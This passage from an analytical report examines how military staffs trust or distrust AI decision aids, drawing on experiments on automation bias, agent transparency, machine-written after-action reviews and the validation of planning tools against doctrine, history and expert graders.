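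The 44% in the last row is too doubtful to use as a rate of algorithm aversion, although Kahn and colleagues read the figures in that row as strong evidence of it. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which makes about 524 rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but their table counts 516 rounds, about twice as many as there should have been. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet was right, the AI agreed, and the cadet sensibly kept the same answer. That method would make a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly appear to reject good advice in about half the rounds. The comparison of wrong advice does not have this problem, because cadets had to change their answer to follow it.

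The study also could not detect omissions, since participants never had the chance to correct an answer without first seeing advice.

The participants were cadets, not yet officers, who volunteered from a single course. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training probably differs from that of the average member of the military today.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross with a larger military sample, found the opposite of automation bias. It used a replica of a real targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 military personnel. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) explains that they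 approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. More detailed information removed the difference.

This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a machine, but it does not show how well they judged the strikes. A soldier can also approve a bad target on a human analyst's word without checking it, and comparing the two sources cannot reveal that failure. People may also behave differently in an experiment than in a war. A reader of Schneier on Security pointed to reports, quoted in the paper, that operators in Gaza approved some of the Lavender system's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong.

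Experienced officers also express conditional trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI more when it was used for non-lethal purposes, was more precise, and was subject to some human control and international oversight. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot could understand morality, and none reported following its advice blindly. These are self-reported attitudes, and few people would describe themselves as following anything blindly. The Australian Army Research Centre observed people in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and concluded that users may sometimes give the AI's information no weight.

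The experiments produced different results partly because they measured different things. Holbrook and colleagues asked people to choose between a shaky memory and a confident adviser, while the Israeli study compared software with an officer as the authority for a strike. A staff deciding whether to believe a travel-time estimate has longer to decide than Holbrook's participants and usually less at stake than those in the Israeli study, so neither result can be applied to that decision with much confidence. The July game is closer to a staff's work, but it is only one game.

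### Patriot and Vincennes

Accidents have resulted from both too much trust in machines and too little. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn, citing a British defence ministry accident summary and a study by the Patriot specialist John Hawley, describe a chain of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and established practice was to leave the automatic settings in place, so the crews' trust was partly their organisation's decision. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standing procedures have operators rely on an AI tool more than its accuracy warrants, whoever wrote the procedures is at fault.

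In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The crew needed a quick way to check whether the system's identification or their own had better evidence behind it. A general rule to override the machine when in doubt would not have helped.

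### Showing the machine's reasons

One possible remedy is for the software to show why it recommends something. The US Army Research Laboratory has studied this for years as "agent transparency". Its researchers distinguish between showing what an agent proposes, the reasons for the proposal, and the predicted outcome with its uncertainty.

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of them wrong, at one of three levels of transparency. In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route, and access to RoboLeader's reasoning made them less complacent. But when the display added information that created ambiguity, complacency returned, performance fell and participants were worse at judging when to trust the agent.

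In the second experiment, participants had information about both the current route and the suggested one. Access to the reasoning made little difference to complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Seeing the reasoning may therefore help most when a person has no other way to check the suggestion. If so, a staff with limited screen space should favour evidence about the alternatives over a longer explanation of the recommended plan.

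Other experiments were more encouraging. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, participants directed several unmanned vehicles while an agent offered a first and a second choice of plan for each mission, again at three levels of transparency. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies of such interfaces, reports that transparency can improve performance and help people trust the agent to the right degree. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (Chen and Barnes, 2016) reports the same pattern from user tests. In the 2017 paper's studies, adding uncertainty to the display did not raise trust further. That need not be a failure, since showing people the agent's uncertainty should sometimes lower their trust.

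The extra effort seems manageable, since the 2017 paper found that greater transparency need not increase the workload operators report. But reading still takes time. If a tool offers ten plans and gives 100 words of reasons for each, an officer reading 240 words a minute needs about four minutes. That is a short time for a staff, but much longer than the eight seconds that tools in the DASH trials took to produce ten plans.

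A language model's reasons need more caution than RoboLeader's, because RoboLeader gave participants brief messages that the researchers had designed, whereas a language model can make its reasons up. More detail also made the Israeli personnel more willing to approve strikes based on the software's information. That helps if they had been rejecting good advice, but does harm if the advice was bad and the detail only made it look better. Kahn and colleagues, summarising other research, write that the most effective designs make users check the output independently, and that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For a force ratio, this suggests a button that opens the unit list and the table of combat values, so that an officer can redo the calculation.

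### Training

Horowitz thinks the cadet study suggests that training could reduce automation bias. The study did not test this, because it did not assign some cadets to a course and others to none. The difference between cadets and civilians may come from West Point's teaching about AI, but it may also come from the kind of people who go there, their general military training, or the three years between the surveys. Any benefit may also be limited to resisting wrong advice, because Kahn and colleagues found no sign that cadets were more willing than civilians to follow correct advice.

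The nine-country results are a reason for caution about very short courses. If a little familiarity increases reliance, an hour's demonstration in which everything works could make officers check less. Wilcox and Metcalf instead recommend making the models fail in training, so that planners see their limits before relying on them in operations. An instructor could hide ten errors in a set of summaries and count how many the staff finds. The set should also include some surprising but correct results, because a staff could otherwise score well by rejecting everything.

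Such exercises may become more necessary as the tools improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose a tool gets 20 estimates in 100 wrong and a wary staff catches 18 of them, so two get through. A better version gets only four wrong, but the staff has mostly stopped checking and catches one. Three errors now get through, although the tool makes a fifth as many. In this invented example, the staff would have to catch at least two of the four errors to be no worse off than before.

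In addition to training, CSET recommends formal qualifications for operators, examinations for those involved in lethal operations, and criteria for when and where a unit may use a tool. It also recommends that units record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes. These proposals are sensible because armed forces manage other dangerous equipment in similar ways, but they do not come from trials.

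### Thinking first

Wilcox and Metcalf advise officers to think about a problem before putting it to the machine. This gives officers an independent estimate to compare with the tool's, but the evidence that it prevents over-trust is weak. In both aircraft experiments and both drone experiments, every participant answered before seeing any advice, and many then abandoned correct answers. The War College team had a brief period without Donovan and still adopted the tool's first plan. The experiments don't show that thinking first is useless, because none of them had a comparison group that saw the advice first. People without an answer of their own might have done even worse.

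How the officer handles two different answers probably matters more. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* argues that people tend to average the machine's estimate with their own. This can work well when two estimates of the same quantity have independent errors, but it works badly when the estimates are of different quantities. If the tool gives 90 minutes for the reserve's drive and the officer has estimated 200 minutes until the reserve can fight, the average of 145 minutes is a useful estimate of neither. The officer should find out why the figures differ before changing either.

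In their account for the Modern War Institute, the Louisiana brigade's officers describe another way to keep the staff doing the thinking. AI played a secondary role while the officers developed courses of action, but the executive officer had a tool write pointed questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery's schedule if the main force broke through 30 minutes early. The officers had to answer them at their planning meeting. This should reduce anchoring, since the tool proposes no plan, though it can still steer attention towards the questions it writes. The account describes the brigade's practice but doesn't compare it with any other.

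### A procedure for the staff

The following steps might take 15 minutes for an important decision. The battalion in the earlier example had only 70 minutes to ask for its reserve, so a delay of that length would matter. A staff should therefore use all the steps only where an error would change the plan.

1. **Write down an estimate before opening the tool's answer.** One officer notes a figure or a rough plan, the main reason for it and what would change it. The experiments show that this alone does not stop people from giving way to bad advice. Whether it reduces the problem is untested in them.

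2. **Say what each figure measures.** The briefing officer completes the sentence "90% of what?" or "90 minutes from when to when?" No experiment described here tests this step, but it costs a few seconds and is aimed directly at misread confidence scores.

3. **Explain any difference before changing an answer.** If the tool and the officer disagree, someone checks the inputs that matter most, such as the time of the last report or the stock of ammunition. The same check applies when the officer wants to reject the tool's answer. Research on automation bias supports independent checking, according to Kahn and colleagues, but this particular form of it is untested.

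4. **Ask for the reasons and for evidence about the alternatives.** The Army's transparency experiments support this in part. Reasons reduced complacency in one convoy experiment, had little effect in the other, and did harm when the extra information was ambiguous. The officer should therefore ask for the two or three facts on which the recommendation depends, and check them at the source.

5. **Give one officer the job of finding what is missing.** That officer works from the original order and the map, without the tool's summary, and lists subjects, units and options that the staff has not discussed. The experiments on aircraft and drones did not measure omissions, so this step is untested. The missing Taiwan question is a reason to try it.

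6. **Explain the plan with the screen off.** Wilcox and Metcalf advise users to stop and work without the machine when it begins to erode their understanding of the plan or the mission. An officer who cannot explain why the reserve waits where it does has reached that point. This is also untested.

7. **Record what the staff did with the advice.** A line is enough: "Tool 90 minutes, staff 200, used 200, tool omitted loading and handover." The record should include advice that the staff accepted and advice that it rejected, because a list of the tool's failures alone would teach officers to distrust it even when it is right. CSET recommends keeping records of errors, but does not offer a trial showing that they improve later decisions.

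## Using machine summaries in the debrief

A note such as "Tool 90 minutes, staff 200, used 200" is most useful in the after-action review, because it shows what the staff believed at the time, which few other records do. Software can now rebuild a timeline from a day's logs in minutes and write an account of the battle around it. That account helps with some of the review's four questions much more than with others.

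The U.S. Army's training manual *FM 7-0* (2021) lists the debrief agenda as what was supposed to happen, what did happen, what was right or wrong about it, and how to do the task properly next time. The U.S. Army's *After Action Reviews and Reports*, an appendix to another of its guides, explicitly includes the question of why it happened. This difference matters because a log can show that the reserve arrived 40 minutes too late without recording why.

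### The plan as people understood it

Software can collect an order, its later changes and the time headquarters sent each one, but it can't tell from these how the recipients understood the order. Suppose the order read, "Reserve ready to support the battalion by 16:00." The brigade commander may have wanted the reserve in its new positions by then, while the company commander thought it only had to be ready to drive. If the log shows the company waiting beside its vehicles at 16:00, a program could mark the company as on time or late, depending on which meaning of "ready" someone gave the program.

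The same problem affects a chatbot that the Swedish company Saab planned to release in mid-2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Saab developing minimally viable AI-assisted after-action review platform* (2025), an officer can ask it how a platoon performed. It answers by comparing data from GPS devices and other sensors with goals that users loaded beforehand. If the commander changed the platoon's objective by radio at noon and nobody updated the goals, the chatbot could report that the platoon failed when it had followed its orders.

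### What happened, in a simulation and in the field

A simulation's log holds ground truth about the simulated battle, down to each shot and each loss. Field records hold what sensors and people managed to capture. For a fight over a bridge, the difference might look like this:

| Question | Simulation log | Field records |
|---|---|---|
| When did the first enemy tank cross? | The exact time | The time of the first report, perhaps minutes late |
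| How many enemy tanks did the battalion destroy? | An exact count | Claims, sometimes two for the same tank |
| What did the staff's map show at 14:00? | The map, if someone saved it | The map, if someone saved it |
| Why did the brigade commander take 20 minutes to release the reserve? | No answer, unless software played the commander | No answer, unless someone asks |

The third row, the saved display, is easy to overlook. A staff that saves its display can compare it with a simulation's ground truth and see which errors in the map led to which decisions. Without it, reviewers will tend to judge a decision made at 14:00 by what everyone knew at 18:00.

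Field exercises fall between simulations and war in how much they record, because both sides can carry trackers. A Saab manager told Breaking Defense that the company sometimes calls its data "God's truth", since GPS shows exactly where everyone was. That data can settle an argument about who reached a crossroads first. But GPS doesn't show what a driver could see, or whether a vehicle stopped because of a suspected mine or a broken track. Another Saab executive said the software would not miss things, but that can only be true of things the sensors record.

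Some exercises rely more on people to collect the data. Modern War Institute's *Updating the After-Action Review* describes a tool used at the US Army's training centre for the Pacific. Observers who accompany the units submit digital forms, and charts of losses, artillery effectiveness and medical evacuation times update as the forms arrive. In jungle, mountains or the Arctic, the observers often have no internet connection, so they radio their reports to an operator who types them in. An hour with no entries on a chart may therefore only mean that the observers could not get a signal.

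The Army also uses these reviews in combat, according to the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025). In combat, the enemy carries no trackers, and the unit's own situation reports, including any sent through ODIN, show what people reported and when. A program can put these reports in order, but it should label the result as a timeline of reports.

### A simulation report in one to five minutes

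*Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (Zhang and Li, 2025) describes a system from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence company, that writes the whole analysis. The system turns the output of simulated battles between a red and a blue side into five types of report. Zhang and Li found that a single instruction to a language model did not produce a good report, so they divided the work into stages.

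For the event-analysis report, the model first extracts chart data in a fixed format, and a separate tool draws the charts. The model then reconstructs the course of the battle from the simulation's files and summarises it. Finally, it calls a tool to calculate each side's hit rate and uses the result to assess what each side could do.

This leaves the arithmetic to a calculator, but the model still affects the numbers the calculator receives. If one side fired 40 missiles and hit with 12, its hit rate was 30%. If the model omits ten of the misses, the calculator will correctly divide 12 by 30 and report 40%.

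Zhang and Li tested the system on five variations of one basic scenario, with ten trials of each. A report took roughly one to five minutes. Three people and three language models scored the reports out of ten. The table gives the people's average scores for reports by the largest of the three models tested, Qwen3-235B. The baseline used the same model without the stages or tools.

| Report | Made from | Staged method | Baseline |
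|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of both sides in one trial | Calculated measures | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Comparison of different settings | Calculated measures | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Event analysis of one trial | Files recording the battle over time | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| All the trials of one case | Files recording the battles over time | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Comparison of all the cases | Summaries of the cases | 7.9 | 6.1 |

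The staged method also beat the baseline with the two smaller models and when language models did the scoring, so the advantage is probably real. It's less clear what the advantage consists of. Accuracy and practicality each make up 30% of the score, and completeness and layout 20% each. The baseline had no tool for drawing charts, which presumably lowered its layout score. But even if the baseline had scored 1 for layout and the staged method 10, that would explain only 1.8 points of the nearly two-point gap in the event-analysis report, so the raters must have seen some other improvement.

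The scores are weak evidence of how many of a report's statements are true. A report with full marks for everything else could reach 8.3 with less than 4.5 out of 10 for accuracy. Zhang and Li publish no separate accuracy scores or error rate. They instruct the model to check its work for obvious numerical errors, but they describe no independent program that does so. The simulation platform also calculates key measures from the same files, so a staff could do this check itself by comparing every figure in 20 reports with the platform's own.

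### Seven wins in ten

A report on ten trials might state that Blue completed its mission in seven of them, and a reader might conclude that the plan works 70% of the time. Ten trials can't support that conclusion. One standard way to calculate the range of plausible success rates, the Wilson interval, is

range = (p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.7 and n = 10, the range runs from about 40% to 89%. The plan might fail more often than it succeeds, or it might almost always work. Seventy successes in 100 trials would narrow the range to between 60% and 78%.

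Comparisons between settings are even less reliable. If two settings each win half the time in the long run, their results over ten trials each will differ by three or more wins in about 26% of comparisons. With five such settings, the best and worst will differ by three or four wins on average. A model asked to explain why one setting won seven times and another four could easily write a convincing explanation for a difference caused by chance.

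Zhang and Li ask the model to summarise each side's average hit rate across trials, which can be calculated in two ways. If a side hits with one of two missiles in one trial and ten of 100 in the next, the average of the two rates is 30%, but only about 11% of all its missiles hit. The report should state which figure it gives, along with the number of missiles.

### Why the bridge fell

Suppose the battalion lost the bridge, and the log shows that the brigade commander took 20 minutes to approve its request for the reserve. The delay may not have caused the loss, because the bridge might have fallen anyway. The log also doesn't give the reason for the delay. The commander may have doubted the battalion's report, expected a bigger attack elsewhere, or been on the radio to someone else. A saved display would show what was on the screen during those minutes, but not whether the commander looked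 at it.

A language model will usually give a reason when asked. Zhang and Li instruct theirs to provide "reasonable cause analysis", but a reasonable cause is easy to write for almost any sequence of events. Older software also looked for causes in training logs. *Performance Assessment to Enhance Training Effectiveness* (Stevens-Adams, Basilico and colleagues, 2010) mentions a 2005 tool that searched for causal links between students' errors and bad outcomes, then used a set of rules to point out the correct behaviour. Unlike a language model, such a tool had rules that an officer who disagreed with it could read.

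In a simulation, the staff can test a causal claim by changing one thing and running the battle again. Suppose the battalion holds the bridge in three of ten runs with a 20-minute delay and in eight of ten with a five-minute delay. If the battalion had a 50% chance of holding the bridge with either delay, a gap that large would occur in only about 4% of comparisons, so the delay probably matters in the model. Using the same random draws for both versions would make the comparison more precise. If the staff also gave the battalion more ammunition, it couldn't tell which change had helped.

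The rerun tests whether the delay mattered, but not the explanation of how it mattered. A report might claim that quicker approval let the reserve reach the ridge before the enemy's second company did. Staff can check that claim against the simulation's logs. If the reserve arrived after that company in most of the runs that Blue won, the explanation is wrong even though the delay mattered.

All of this holds only inside the model. A real enemy might have seen the reserve coming and attacked somewhere else, and after a field operation the simulation has to start from incomplete reports.

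In training, a simpler way to learn some causes is to ask the opposing force, which the U.S. Army manual recommends including in the review. The second company's GPS track doesn't record why it went to the ridge, but the staff can ask the opposing force's commander. The answer may be incomplete or flattering.

### LogiDebrief

Software is better suited to judging what went right and wrong when a unit has written procedures. *LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks emergency calls in Nashville, Tennessee, against 2,215 formal requirements drawn from the call-takers' manuals. Each requirement includes the conditions under which it applies. If a snake has bitten the patient, for example, the call-taker should tell the caller not to raise the limb, but for other animal bites the advice is to raise it. A language model answers yes-or-no questions about the call,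 such as whether the caller mentioned a snake, and the formal rules determine what the call-taker should have done.

With GPT-4o as the language model, the system achieved an F1 score of 94% for complete review forms on real calls, where every entry had to be right. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms. The same model scored 59% when it worked from the manuals and examples without the formal rules. Professionals make few mistakes, so the researchers created 13,200 simulated calls with deliberate omissions, and the results were similar. The system sends an answer to a person when the model's confidence in it is below 70%. Newer models might narrow the gap, but the formal rules would still have the advantage that an officer could inspect them.

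The claimed saving of 312 working hours is less well supported. It equals 11 minutes for each of 1,701 calls, but people also reviewed 1,244 of those calls, so the saving during the study was probably closer to 84 hours.

The military equivalent would be a task with a set format and deadlines, such as the exchange between an artillery observer and the centre that directs the guns. Salisbury and Huberdeau used this exchange in a small study of automated grading, *Large Language Models for Automated Grading and Synthetic Data Generation*. Combat medicine is another candidate, and *Use of Large Language Models in Assessing Training Performance* (VanVoorst, Meissner and colleagues, 2024) describes AI tools for reviewing that training. Instructors can use a rule to check whether the observer corrected the first shot within two minutes, but not to judge whether the target was worth firing at. A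 unit can also follow every rule and still fail its mission.

### Whether anyone learns more

A debrief is most useful when it helps a staff answer the last question, what to change, but there is little evidence that machine summaries help with this. Villado and Arthur (2013), in *The Comparative Effect of Subjective and Objective After-Action Reviews on Team Performance*, found that teams that held reviews performed better than teams that did not. Reviews that used an objective record were not significantly better than those that relied on memory. That doesn't prove a record is useless, but a unit without good logs can still hold a worthwhile review.

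Stevens-Adams and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on automated debriefing with a military task. They trained 22 civilian volunteers on a simulator for the E-2, the US Navy's radar aircraft. Twelve received only spoken feedback from the instructor. For the other ten, the instructor also had a tool that compared the trainees' actions with experts' and flagged moments to replay. In later tests, the group with the tool sent fighters to meet approaching threats sooner and labelled neutral aircraft faster and more accurately. Very few people in either group managed the third and hardest task, moving fighters to fill a gap in the defences.

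The result is promising but fragile, because the t values, between 1.69 and 2.03, fall short of the roughly 2.09 needed for statistical significance in a two-sided test on 22 people. The tool also assisted an instructor rather than replacing one. Michel, Wohleber and Stensrud, who reviewed ways to debrief people without an instructor, note that expert guidance combined with structured discussion has worked particularly well in military training.

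People's preference for AI feedback is a poor measure of whether it improves their skills. In *FaciliTrain* (2026), a study of people learning to lead group discussions, trainees strongly preferred AI feedback to practising alone, but those who received it performed about as well as those who did not. In a study of LogiDebrief, 25 of 27 people preferred its feedback to traditional feedback, but Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the participants handled later calls better.

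A unit needs to test the machine's suggestions as it would anyone else's, because a recommended change to its procedures might come from a lucky run of seven wins. The unit can try the change in the next exercise, with one person responsible for it and a measure agreed in advance, such as the minutes between a request for the reserve and its approval.

### Putting people's accounts first

The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) describes a review as a discussion that lets soldiers discover for themselves what happened. A finished machine account at the start could undermine this through anchoring. It could also cost the review the information that logs lack, because people may stop mentioning what the screen doesn't show. A one-hour debrief could run like this:

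| Minutes | What the participants do | What the machine shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Write down what they knew, expected and intended at the key moments | Nothing |
| 10–20 | Compare their accounts, including the opposing force's | A map without units |
| 20–30 | Mark where the timeline differs from their accounts, and keep the originals | Times, positions and counts, with gaps marked |
| 30–45 | Discuss the causes, then compare their explanations with the machine's | Its explanations, with the log entries and any reruns behind them |
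| 45–60 | Choose one or two changes and decide who will test them | Its suggestions, after the participants have made their own |

Nobody appears to have tested this order with machine-written military debriefs. The closest evidence comes from police work, where officers may write a statement before or after watching their body-camera footage. Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020), in *Law and (rec)order*, had 97 students watch a theft in virtual reality while a camera on their chests recorded part of the scene. A week later, about half wrote a statement before watching any film. Participants then watched either their own footage or an unrelated film, and wrote or revised their statements.

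Students who saw the footage gave over 40 correct details on average, compared with 29 for the others, and made fewer mistakes. But those who wrote first and then watched the footage also deleted an average of 2.3 correct details, while those who saw the unrelated film deleted almost none. Details the camera had missed made up an average of 4% of the correct details in final statements by students who saw the footage, compared with 8% for the others. Writing first did not prevent this reduction.

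Vredeveldt and Kesteloo, in *Researchers*, report more favourable results from a Dutch field experiment. About 100 police officers took part in a training arrest and wrote a report before or after watching the footage. Reports that officers wrote first and then revised became significantly more accurate and complete. They recommend keeping the first report and marking every later change with its source. Keeping the first report also deals with the problem in Adams and colleagues' study, because it still contains any detail deleted from the second version.

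The share of American police agencies that let officers watch the video before making a statement after a critical incident fell from about 92% to 56% in ten years, according to a 2023 survey cited by the U.S. Department of Justice. *Police recruits' perceptions of the utility of viewing body-worn camera footage* suggests that the right time to watch the video depends on whether the aim is a full account or the officer's own recollection. An after-action review needs both a full account and the participants' own recollections.

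A machine's account may sway people differently from film because it can contain a false explanation as well as leave things out. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), trainee therapists revised 15 of 17 responses after seeing AI feedback. They combined their own wording with the AI's in ten cases and copied the AI's version in five. In a military trial, researchers could plant a few errors in the machine's timeline, show it to some teams before they write their accounts and to others afterwards, and count how many errors end up in the agreed version.

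## Testing a tool against doctrine, history and human judgement

Trials with planted errors show how people respond to a tool's mistakes. A staff also needs to know how often the tool makes them. Testers can compare its output with doctrine, past battles or the judgement of experienced officers, but the output can match any of these and the tool can still be unfit for the staff's intended use.

### Approved for what?

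The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, sets the military's general rules for testing models in *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). Verification means checking that a program does what its developers designed it to do. In FOI's model, that would include checking that the program reads the right row of its loss table, and it could pass even if every number in the table were wrong. Validation means measuring how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. A tester would have to find out whether attackers in the kind of fight that row describes really lose about the percentage it gives. Accreditation is an official decision to accept the model for a specific purpose.

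A description of the model's intended use has to cover the kind of problem, how people will apply the model and what kind of output they will use. FOI's model might be good enough to teach lieutenants why it helps to fight an enemy battalion piece by piece. That lesson would probably hold even if every loss figure were off by a third. Choosing tonight's defence of Rådmansö requires far more accuracy, because a small error can change which plan ranks first. Validating the model for the classroom would therefore provide very little evidence about whether it can choose a defence.

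The American rules don't bind a Swedish laboratory, but they are a useful guide to what an officer can ask for. They require records to identify the version tested, its intended use and the dates of its data, so an officer can check whether the tool in use is the approved version. The Defense Intelligence Agency, not the builder, has final authority over whether a US model represents foreign forces accurately enough.

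A language model that writes briefs doesn't fit these definitions well, because it isn't built to represent a battle. A separate Department of Defense manual, *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But the necessary methods and tools "are still emerging", according to the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

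### One fight, seen from both sides

FOI took its loss table from the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth, so it is natural to test it against doctrine first. In one test, which needs no data, the tester looks up a fight in which Blue attacks Red, then swaps the colours and looks it up again. The attacker's percentage losses should be the same both times, and so should the defender's.

Schubert and colleagues' table fails this test for a deliberate attack on a prepared defence by a force with half the defender's strength:

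| | Attacker loses | Defender loses |
|---|---|---|
| Blue attacks Red | 20% | 20% |
| Red attacks Blue | 65% | 10% |

The gap is large enough to decide a battle, because FOI's model repeats the exchange until one side falls to 30% of its strength. Suppose both sides start at full strength. If Red attacks, it has 35% left after one round and drops out early in the next, while Blue keeps almost 90% and wins easily. If Blue attacks, both sides lose a fifth of their remaining strength in every round, so the ratio between them never changes and both reach 30% in the sixth round.

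Apart from meeting engagements, in which both sides are advancing, the table allows 28 comparisons of this kind, and 25 match exactly. Two of the three mismatches occur when the defender has three times the attacker's strength. The mismatches look like slips rather than the result of one army being better than the other. A difference in quality should affect the whole table, not three entries, and should favour the same side each time, but two of the mismatches favour Blue and one favours Red.

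The mirror test can't detect an error that appears in both sides' figures. In a meeting engagement, either side loses 10% when it has three times the enemy's strength, but 50% when it has four times. The 50% may be a typing error for 5%, which the table gives in similar cases elsewhere. A tester can find such entries by checking that a side's losses never rise as it gets stronger. The entries for attacks on a prepared defence also fail this check, since an attacker loses 30% with a third of the defender's strength but 40% with equal strength.

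The next step would be to compare the table with the sources that Schubert and colleagues cite for it, Zanella's monograph and the 2021 force ratio calculator. This would show whether FOI copied the odd entries from those sources or someone introduced them later, but not how many troops an attacker really loses. The paper describes the losses as "presumed" in one place and as based on historical data in another.

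Agreement with doctrine shows that a tool follows accepted rules, but not that its forecasts are accurate. A tool that always demanded a three-to-one force advantage for an attack would follow a well-known rule and still forecast badly. Conformity is still worth testing for some purposes, such as checking that a neighbouring unit will understand an order. Doctrine is also a reasonable standard for which subjects a mission analysis should cover, but a poor one for judging forecasts, such as whether the battalion will hold until 16:00.

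### Forecasting battles that are already over

A staff can back-test that kind of forecast by giving the tool the situation before a past battle, recording its forecast and comparing it with what happened. The battles should be chosen by a fixed rule, such as every division-level attack in one campaign, because a hand-picked list can make almost any tool look good. It also helps to run each battle twice, once with the historian's corrected map and once with the reports the staff had that morning. A tool that succeeds only with the corrected map may have a sound formula, but a staff in the field couldn't rely on it.

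The tool also has to forecast better than a simple rule. In the Dupuy Institute's division-level engagements, always forecasting an attacker win would have been right 69% of the time. Suppose a tool forecasts 30 of 40 such battles correctly, or 75%. The 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from about 60% to 86%, which includes 69%, so the tester couldn't tell whether the tool was better than the rule.

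A developer who already knows the results can easily produce an impressive score by accident. Suppose the developer has ten past battles and tries 100 unrelated settings for the model's weights, none of which can forecast better than chance. Each setting gets about five battles right on average. But there is a 66% chance that at least one gets nine or ten right, and the developer will keep that one. On ten new battles, it would again get about five right on average.

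The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) forbids testers from validating a model with data used to create, fit or train it. The manual is for simulations that stand in for live tests of weapons and other systems, but the reasoning applies just as well to planning tools. FOI's advance rates come from Dupuy's work on past battles, so a fair test would have to exclude any battle that Dupuy used to set them.

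This is harder with a language model, because its training data probably includes accounts of Kursk and it may repeat the known result. Changing the names may not be enough, since the dates, the ground or the numbers of tanks could still identify the battle. Unpublished records of recent exercises are safer. They can also record the movements of platoons, which suits FOI's model better than the whole divisions covered by many historical databases. But exercises don't produce real combat deaths, so their records are a better test of travel times than of losses.

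A successful back-test applies only to conditions like those in the test. According to the manual, a model can be valid under some conditions and not others, and a lack of live data may prevent its accreditation for the rest. The manual allows testers to extend results to untested conditions using physical laws or other well-established knowledge, provided they state the limits and the uncertainty. On that basis, a staff could extend a travel-time formula from a 20-kilometre road to a 30-kilometre one. There is no comparable law for when an attacker will give up, so test results from open country would be a weak basis for forecasting a fight in a town.

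Schubert and colleagues report no back-test of FOI's model in their paper. They list an offline evaluation of the simulated results among the open research questions.

### When four planners disagree

A brief can't be checked against the result of a battle, so researchers usually ask experts to judge it. For MA-Bench, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had four qualified military planners grade ten briefs on 19 requirements each, making 190 verdicts of pass or fail. The planners' agreement, measured by a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42. The general formula for kappa is

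kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two planners each passed half of the items, they would agree on 50% by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.42 would mean that they agreed on 71%. Statisticians often call a kappa of 0.42 moderate. Kappa for individual pairs of planners ranged from 0.30 to 0.60, and the four planners split two against two on 26 of the 190 verdicts. A tool's score can therefore depend on which officer grades it.

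The language model that graded the benchmark matched the planners' majority on 78% of the other 164 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.54. These figures overstate its reliability relative to the planners', because a majority is steadier than any one person and the hardest items had been dropped when the planners tied. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by testing each planner against the majority of the other three. The planners averaged 0.52 and the model 0.46, so the model was slightly worse than a typical planner.

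Even that result may slightly overstate how well the grading model agrees with the planners, because the researchers chose the model, and one of two versions of its instructions, partly by how well they matched these same planners' verdicts. They had few options to choose from, so the effect is probably small, but checking the model against a new set of verdicts would settle the question.

The model was much less dependable at judging critical mistakes. Among the 22 majority verdicts on these mistakes, the planners found the mistake in 9% and the model in 45%. A confusing form may explain some of this gap, because a "pass" on these items meant that the brief had made the mistake, and the researchers later corrected 13 items worded the other way round. Until someone repeats the comparison, a staff shouldn't treat the model's count of critical mistakes as a measured error rate.

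Like the model, the planners graded without seeing the source documents. Their agreement with the model is evidence that both applied the list of requirements in a similar way, but not that a brief with a higher score leads to a better plan. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that testing this would require experts to read the documents and judge whole briefs.

A staff that uses expert graders should record where they disagree instead of averaging their scores. If a tool leaves a ford out of a brief, it has clearly failed when all four officers grading it say the brief needed to mention the ford, but not when they split evenly.

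### Forty-eight teams and three language models

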